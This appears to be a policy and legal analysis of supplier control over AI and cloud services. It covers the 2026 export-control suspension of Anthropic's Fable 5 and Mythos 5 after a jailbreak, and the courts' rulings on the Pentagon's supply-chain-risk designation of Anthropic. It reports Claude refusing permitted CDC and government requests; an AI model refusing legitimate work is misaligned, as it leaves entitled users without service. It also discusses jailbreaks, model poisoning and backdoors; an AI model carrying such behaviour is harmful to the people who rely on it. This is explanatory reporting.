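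Amazon and Google, which hold the Israeli government's main cloud contract, Project Nimbus, may be less able to do what Microsoft did. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* presents an investigation by the same three outlets, based on leaked Finance Ministry documents that include a final version of the contract. The contract bars the two companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service. Ynet describes the military's cloud as separate from Nimbus, so this term may not cover Unit 8200's recordings.

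In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses. On 8 December 2026, shareholders are due to vote on a proposal that Microsoft report on whether its checks on customers work. A similar proposal won over 26% of the vote in 2025.

### Whether a company should have this power over a state

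Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford and former West Bank correspondent for Haaretz, makes a good case for cutting off abusive customers. Courts in many democracies defer to the government on national security. Unit 8200 had failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and afterwards had strong incentives to collect as much intelligence as it could. If neither judges nor internal watchdogs will restrain such an agency, the company that supplies its infrastructure may be the only outsider that can. IHRB reaches a similar conclusion from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company that lacks the leverage to prevent harm should consider ending the relationship.

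Berger also warns that a private company can end a security agency's service at its own discretion after receiving the agency's most sensitive data. It is also unclear how far the company should extend the withdrawal, since a surveillance unit presumably uses Word, Excel and Windows too. The Israel Democracy Institute calls the episode a "warning shot" and imagines AWS suspending image-recognition services during a military crisis, or Google's app store blocking air raid warnings on the national emergency app. Microsoft's executives are unelected, and the ministry's only reported chance to object was to Microsoft itself.

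The facts support neither argument well. Microsoft stopped supplying a service because it believed its rules had been broken, which matters if the aim is to keep a company from taking part in abuse. But there is no public evidence that this helped the people on the recordings. The archive apparently survived, and one source told +972 Magazine that the unit could have bought its own servers for significantly less than it cost to use Microsoft's.

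By the Israeli military's own account, the withdrawal did not harm national security. Microsoft left the cybersecurity services running, and the unit had weeks to prepare. But the withdrawn services mostly held an archive, which a rich customer could move to one of several other providers that wanted its business. An army that lost a hosted model overnight after building it into its air defences would be in far more danger, as would a small country with no other supplier.

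Berger predicted that security agencies would respond to such cut-offs by relying less on private companies, particularly foreign ones, but Israel's defence units have so far moved largely to other American companies. If more governments obtain terms like those in the Nimbus contract, a hosting company could discover serious abuse and be technically able to stop it, but only by breaching its contract.

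## The worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That evening Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Microsoft had cut off one customer that it believed had broken its terms, whereas almost none of Anthropic's customers had done anything wrong. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake.

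### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer of these filters, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers can use them.

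Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and is one of its largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way around some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with people on several sides. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day.

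On Friday afternoon the administration called Anthropic and reportedly gave it 90 minutes to act. Herrera and Nolan attribute the figure to a source familiar with Anthropic, and the Miami Herald reports that Axios confirmed it. The written order came hours after the call, at 5:21 pm Eastern time according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Both models were offline by 10 pm.

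Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter. Anthropic now needed a government licence before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Anthropic's other models were unaffected.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. It could have blocked internet addresses outside the United States fairly easily, but the order also covered foreigners inside the country, and an internet address does not show citizenship. Checking passports would not have been enough either, because the rules exempt lawful permanent residents, who hold foreign passports.

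Business accounts made the problem worse. Suppose a Chicago insurer's claims system sends Fable 5 four thousand questions a day through one account, some from employees and some from a program that runs overnight. Anthropic can see the account, but not that one of the employees using it is a Canadian on a work visa. According to Ansari, identity checks work well enough for a few large customers who rent computers to train models, but are harder to apply to requests to run a model, which are small, numerous and often generated by programs. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned customers that they might have to keep foreign staff from reaching a controlled model through an internal tool.

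Anthropic might have kept some Americans connected if it had had a few weeks to collect declarations from its customers, but it had only an evening and faced criminal penalties for mistakes. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, acknowledges that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it did show American customers how disruptive the order was. Lutnick's second letter, two weeks after the first, divided users more simply. It approved named organisations together with their foreign employees, so nobody had to check individual passports.

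### How the order reached customers of Amazon and Google

Many customers had bought access to Fable 5 from a cloud host rather than from Anthropic. The order was addressed to Anthropic, which then had to go through AWS to switch off the model on Amazon Bedrock. On 12 June, AWS posted a notice telling customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". The outage tracker IsDown, which graded the incident "Minor", preserves the notice in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

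The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot also lost the model, and that sessions already running began to fail. Customers had some reason to expect longer access, because AWS's documentation page for the model, *Claude Fable 5*, gave 9 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date. Customers using a European data centre lost access too. Yun (2026), announcing the launch for AWS, listed Stockholm as one of the two regions where Bedrock offered Fable 5, and the shutdown covered both Stockholm and Virginia.

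Google, which also hosts Claude, gives customers access to models of this kind only if they accept its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last amended on 30 July 2026. According to Google's documentation, the addendum covers all versions of Fable and Mythos and several OpenAI models. Someone with authority to bind the organisation must consent once for each project. The addendum allows Google to store the customer's questions and the model's answers for up to 30 days and review them for misuse, using human reviewers if necessary. The 27 May version allowed storage for up to 60 days. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the customer must also agree to share this data with Anthropic.

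The addendum lasts as long as the project, and a customer who regrets consenting can only stop using the models. It also has no clause on government orders. Google's documentation warns that severe or repeated abuse may lead to suspension, but that would not describe most of the people who lost Fable 5 in June. Google also makes the use of Claude on its platform subject to Anthropic's commercial terms, so a customer who buys Claude from Google is presumably subject to Anthropic's right to suspend service where the law prohibits providing it, and to its exclusion of liability for doing so.

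### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave no details. Officials and unnamed sources supplied several other reasons:

- David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model, adds that Sacks called the order reluctant.
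- An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.
- Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised this with it.
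- The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. Officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it had cut off a telecoms company promptly when asked.

These reasons call for different remedies. A better filter would fix a jailbreak, but it would not make the government's own networks safer or do anything about a foreign company that already had the less restricted model. The letter's legal ground, diversion to foreign spies, fits the dispute over the list of organisations better than it fits Amazon's discovery. Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military use of Claude, but Sacks denied any connection.

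Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. In the demonstration it reviewed on 12 June, the technique had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and found that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same flaws. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing a model over a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

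Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence contradicting its account. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

A better defence of the order relies on caution. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical argument afterwards. If the filters had failed badly, foreign attackers could have got the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, and nobody could have undone the attacks. That risk would justify a short pause even on fairly weak evidence. It less clearly justifies giving a company 90 minutes' notice if, as a person close to Anthropic told Reuters, the government had helped test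 the model and had approved it three days earlier. An official instead told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

### Export control as an off switch

Lawyers had to guess at the legal basis until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, but they had mostly guessed right. The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had fairly regularly sent such letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. These letters let the department avoid the months of public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

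Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The second is a regulation that allows "is informed" letters when an item might be diverted to military-intelligence users in certain countries.

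The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter required a licence for every foreign person, whether a Canadian programmer or a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown calls this breadth unprecedented.

Lutnick also had to treat the use of a model as an export, although a user in Lyon who asks Fable 5 a question never receives the weights. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The House of Representatives seems to have agreed, since in January 2026 it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

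For foreigners inside the United States, the letter relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats a release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The rule could plausibly cover foreign engineers at Anthropic who handle the weights, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch for ordinary users. The government might answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this to working back from the machine-readable form of a program to its source code. Programmers can do that with effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing that form a release, it is hard to see why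 distillation should make giving users access to a model one.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and Reddie both assumed that the weights stayed on servers controlled by Anthropic or located in the United States. If AWS actually ran Fable 5 in Stockholm, the government might have had a better argument there, because a copy of the weights had crossed a border, which looks much more like an ordinary export. But a licence requirement for that copy would not have covered a customer whose questions went to servers in Virginia.

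Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems more accurate for the ban on ordinary users. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked who would decide when access could resume, and by what criteria.

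Despite these doubts, Anthropic suspended the models and negotiated instead of defying the order or asking a court to block it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and faced criminal penalties. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints. That seems right for software that people can copy, but the developer of a hosted model controls access to it, which is an effective chokepoint. However, the government could not use this chokepoint on foreigners alone.

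On 12 June Anthropic repeated its view that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act would create shutdown powers, but in June the government had to adapt a law about shipments.

### Terms of the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by 14 June, and talks continued for two weeks. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5 again. The letter also cleared Anthropic's foreign employees to use the model. Wingrove and Metz (2026) point out in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The more dangerous version came back first because its users were few and the government knew who they were.

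Commerce lifted the remaining controls on the evening of 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Cloud hosts had to turn it back on separately. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock the same day. As of 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to foreign members of Project Glasswing.

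Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers therefore got back a slightly different product, and in this respect the episode was an override as well as a shutdown.

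Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. An agreed scale might have helped on 12 June, when Anthropic and the White House argued by telephone over whether the same finding was trivial or grave.

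The safeguards did not address users' nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep out foreign nationals. Since Fable 5 returned to users around the world, it seems that Commerce dropped the requirement and Anthropic never had to find a way to meet it.

The government kept the power it had claimed. In the letter of 26 June, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. OpenAI seems to have had that power in mind when, on the same day, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. It did so at the government's request, without any published order.

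### Who paid for the shutdown

The first customer known to have sued was Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". The model had been on sale for only three days when Legion lost access, but the company argued that it could not regain ground lost in such a fast-moving business.

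Legion sued the government, not its supplier, Anthropic. In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion accepts that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had obeyed under threat. Legion asked the court to set aside the order and forbid its enforcement, so even a quick victory would only have restored access. When Commerce lifted the controls a week later, Legion had most of what it wanted but had received no compensation for the interruption.

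Anthropic's suspension clause and exclusion of liability make a claim against the company difficult. A customer with only American staff might still argue that its suspension went further than the law required, because the order did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. Anthropic would reply that it had no other way to obey. Legion would have had a weaker version of this argument, because the order did apply to its Canadian developers.

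Most customers could limit their losses by switching to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Greenberg Traurig cautioned that switching might require new checks, for instance if a regulator or client contract required the company to validate each model before using it. Companies whose products called Fable 5 automatically also had to find every such call.

Anthropic lost sales and some of its reputation for reliability. Its October 2026 prospectus listed the June shutdown among its business risks and warned that similar government action could happen again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption, but its announcement of the return did not mention compensation.

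### Countries that depend on American models

Foreign politicians took the shutdown as a warning about their countries' dependence on AI that others control. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that those who control infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the episode a "wake-up call". In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it was shut down.

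The suspension probably did little immediate damage in hospitals, because three days is not long enough to build a model into patient care and Anthropic's older models kept working. The loss may have mattered more in cybersecurity. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. These allies also waited longer to regain access, because the first exemptions went to American organisations.

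Many of the politicians called for "sovereign AI", meaning a country's control over the models, computers and data it relies on. The Stockholm data centre shows why the models matter as much as the computers. A government could pay for servers on its own soil, staffed by its own citizens, and still lose a hosted American model if Washington gave an order to the developer. To prevent that, it would need a usable copy of the weights that it could run without anyone's permission.

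Few countries can train a model as capable as Fable 5, but the others can download an open-weight model. Axios noted in its report on the lifting of the controls that China was still releasing open-weight models that rival Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic's customers fell back on in June. A foreign ministry that wanted protection from another American shutdown could run one of these, but it would have to decide how far to trust a model trained in China.

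## Claude on US military networks, where its maker had no off switch

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 worldwide in one evening in June 2026. It could not have done the same to Claude Gov, the version of its model that US military and intelligence agencies use. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had nevertheless excluded Anthropic from defence work, partly because officials feared that the company would disable the model during an operation. Two federal courts have reviewed that exclusion and reached opposite results, even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a running copy by the time they ruled.

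### Who runs Claude Gov

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. The fullest public account of the arrangement is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. A summary judgment decides a case without a trial because the facts that matter are not in dispute. Most of the technical detail comes from sworn statements by two Anthropic executives. They have an obvious interest in the case, but the government offered no evidence contradicting their statements and relied on one of them itself.

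Anthropic trains the model and delivers it to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor (a company that contracts directly with the Pentagon), and has no further part in deployment. Military users reach Claude Gov through its partners' platforms. A partner or cloud host could presumably stop the model, as AWS stopped Fable 5 at Anthropic's request, but a defence contractor is unlikely to cut off the military because a developer asked.

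A deployed copy of Claude Gov does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so to change its behaviour, the company has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude before it goes into use. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. The Pentagon then decides whether to approve the new version and when to deploy it.

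Anthropic also sees very little of how the military uses Claude. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. By contrast, Microsoft had billing records to examine when newspapers reported on Unit 8200.

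Anthropic had no way to shut Claude down on US military networks, which is why Judge Lin called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit". The policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. If a unit broke the policy, Anthropic might learn of it months later from a newspaper. It could then complain, sue, or decline to supply the next version, but the copy on the military's network would keep working.

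The policy could still have some effect, since a military lawyer might well refuse to approve a use that breached a contract. But it depended on the customer's willingness to comply.

### Refusals trained into the model

Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse certain requests. These refusals are part of the model's weights, so they work on a network with no connection to Anthropic. After delivery, Anthropic cannot tighten or loosen them, or trigger them at a chosen moment.

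A remote shutdown stops all of a customer's work at a time the supplier picks, whereas a trained refusal affects one kind of request and should appear in the customer's tests as well as in use. The Pentagon can therefore look for refusals before it approves a version, but nobody can quickly remove one that the testers missed. If a static copy wrongly blocks an urgent request in the middle of an operation, the users have to find another way to do the job until a new version arrives. With a hosted model, the supplier can adjust a filter.

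Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency. The commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases look much the same whoever asks them. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even careless.

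It is less clear how far training enforces the two restrictions in the military policy. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically. The appeals court in Washington instead relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it performing certain tasks. Both descriptions may be accurate. Training might make a model refuse a blunt request to choose and kill targets unaided, but a model translating one message at a time has no information about whether the messages come from a mass surveillance programme.

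### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in all the department's contracts for AI services.

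Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it did not think Claude was reliable enough, given the harm a mistake would do. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

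The Pentagon argued that the military answers to the law and to elected leaders, and should not also have to obey rules written by a vendor. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who also filed a brief for the government, makes the practical argument that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product. This is a reasonable concern, and buyers who have it usually choose another supplier. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so.

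On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

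Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for that order.

Government agencies could cut off their own access to Claude, and several did so quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its platform for other agencies. The Pentagon moved more slowly, giving its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Hegseth said that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months.

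### How the backdoor claim fell away

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Amodei, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaved, in the middle of a military operation if it thought its red lines had been crossed. He also feared "drift", in which Claude would gradually get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and warned of a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

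The memo also accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". Michael later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. An officer with two minutes to decide would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. But the call was a condition for getting an exception to a contract term, and Anthropic had no technical means of delaying an operation while it considered the request.

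In Michael's other example, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

The fear of a mid-operation shutdown did not last long in court. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that made no such claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summary judgment stage, the government was telling the court that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

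The government's remaining theory was model poisoning, the idea that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future version before delivering it. This is technically more plausible, because the developer controls training and testers cannot try every situation in which a model will be used. But the Pentagon already tested each version on the kinds of task it planned to use it for, and it presented no evidence that the tests were inadequate. It also decided when to put a new version into use. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only concern specific to Anthropic was that officials did not trust the company.

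### What the California court decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and each designation had to be challenged in a different court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dealt with the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military computer systems. The statute is aimed at "an adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or "otherwise subvert" it.

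Judge Lin held that these words cover covert acts and hacks. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term does neither. She also pointed out that many defence software suppliers could slip something unwanted into an update. If that possibility and a stubborn negotiating position were enough to make a company an adversary, the statute would place almost no limit on the secretary.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The secretary must determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and discuss the alternatives in a notice to Congress, but the record contained only standard phrases. The official negotiating the contract provided the risk assessment, which under the department's rules should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

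Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The evidence of motive was strong. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in a "hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

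The judge set aside the § 3252 designation and blocked most of the agencies involved from carrying out the orders against Anthropic. But she did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or stop the Pentagon from lawfully ending its contracts.

### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, codified at 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could review it, and in April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk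 Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust might be enough to justify the designation.

On 25 September those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which does not imply a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks. Katsas called this a "certainty" and not merely a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*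 (2026).

The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges also had "no quarrel" with the California result, because the older statute is worded more narrowly.

The lack of an off switch did not change the outcome. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

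Katsas nevertheless wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This conflates refusal with shutdown. A model that refuses a task has not shut down, and it can refuse without anyone at Anthropic acting. The passage makes more sense as a worry about untested refusals, which do exist and could matter a great deal in combat. But the best-documented example is the trouble at the disease control agency, where a civilian customer was using the wrong version of the model.

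Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that "or otherwise manipulate", which ends a list about sabotage and malicious functions, should cover only conduct of the same sort. CCIA quotes her describing that conduct as "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Her reading would cover a hidden backdoor but not a refusal that the supplier has disclosed and the customer can test for.

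Henderson seems to have the better reading. If "manipulate" means only to arrange or control, the words before it in the list are nearly redundant, because anyone who sabotages a product or maliciously adds a function to it also controls it in that sense. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "adversary" in one statute and "any person" in the other, presumably for a reason. But an American employee with no foreign ties can also commit sabotage, so "any person" could cover more culprits without covering more kinds of acts.

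### Where the two rulings really conflict

The courts could reach different results under the two statutes without contradicting each other, but their findings on motive are much harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because of a contract dispute, not because of the company's public statements. According to a summary of the ruling in the National Law Review, the majority reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy by Anthropic and kept negotiating even after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continued negotiations, which she said showed that officials would have made a quiet deal once they had punished Anthropic in public.

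The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Judge Lin was also reviewing the president's ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, both announced in angry social media posts and both far broader than any security concern required. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a formal decision about Pentagon purchasing. Even so, Hegseth issued both designations in the same week, and it would be odd if only one of them was retaliation.

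The courts also differed on urgency. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had to move quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had not shown any urgency. Her view fits the facts better, because the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove a product it called an immediate danger.

Anthropic argued before the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could have taken the less intrusive step of just ending its contracts with the company. The majority replied that ending them for the same stated reasons would have hurt the company's reputation just as much, and noted that Anthropic's valuation had since reportedly passed $900 billion. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and costly review of each system that used Claude.

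### Whether an ordinary suspension clause is now a risk

The lawyers in the National Law Review argue that the D.C. Circuit's reading would let the government designate software companies well beyond AI as supply chain risks. A company that sells software online could qualify because it can usually cut off a customer for not paying, and could therefore "deny" the government access. A developer that can send out updates could also qualify, because it could "manipulate" its application.

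The wording supports them. For example, an accounting service might have the right to suspend any account sixty days overdue. Its American owner is "any person". Disabling an account controls the product's operation, which is "manipulate" in the majority's sense. A suspension also fits the majority's definition of "deny", which according to CCIA is "to decline to grant or allow". The owner's motive, collecting a debt, is irrelevant. The owner also need not have suspended anybody, because the statute is about what a person may do.

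Microsoft's document-reading containers, which stop when they cannot report usage for billing, and any model on an expiring licence would fit the definition better than Claude Gov does. Anthropic, which had no such way to stop Claude Gov, lost.

Even when a supplier meets the definition, the secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. For the accounting service, the Pentagon has easy alternatives, such as paying its bills or negotiating a term that forbids suspension during military operations. For updates, it can test each one before installing it, as it already does with Claude. The secretary would find it hard to honestly justify excluding a supplier willing to agree to such terms. Anthropic was in a weaker position because it had refused for months to give up the two restrictions the Pentagon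 objected to.

These further steps protect a supplier more when judges examine them closely, and the D.C. Circuit did not examine them very closely. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes the majority on the need for "more deference" to the Pentagon where national security is involved.

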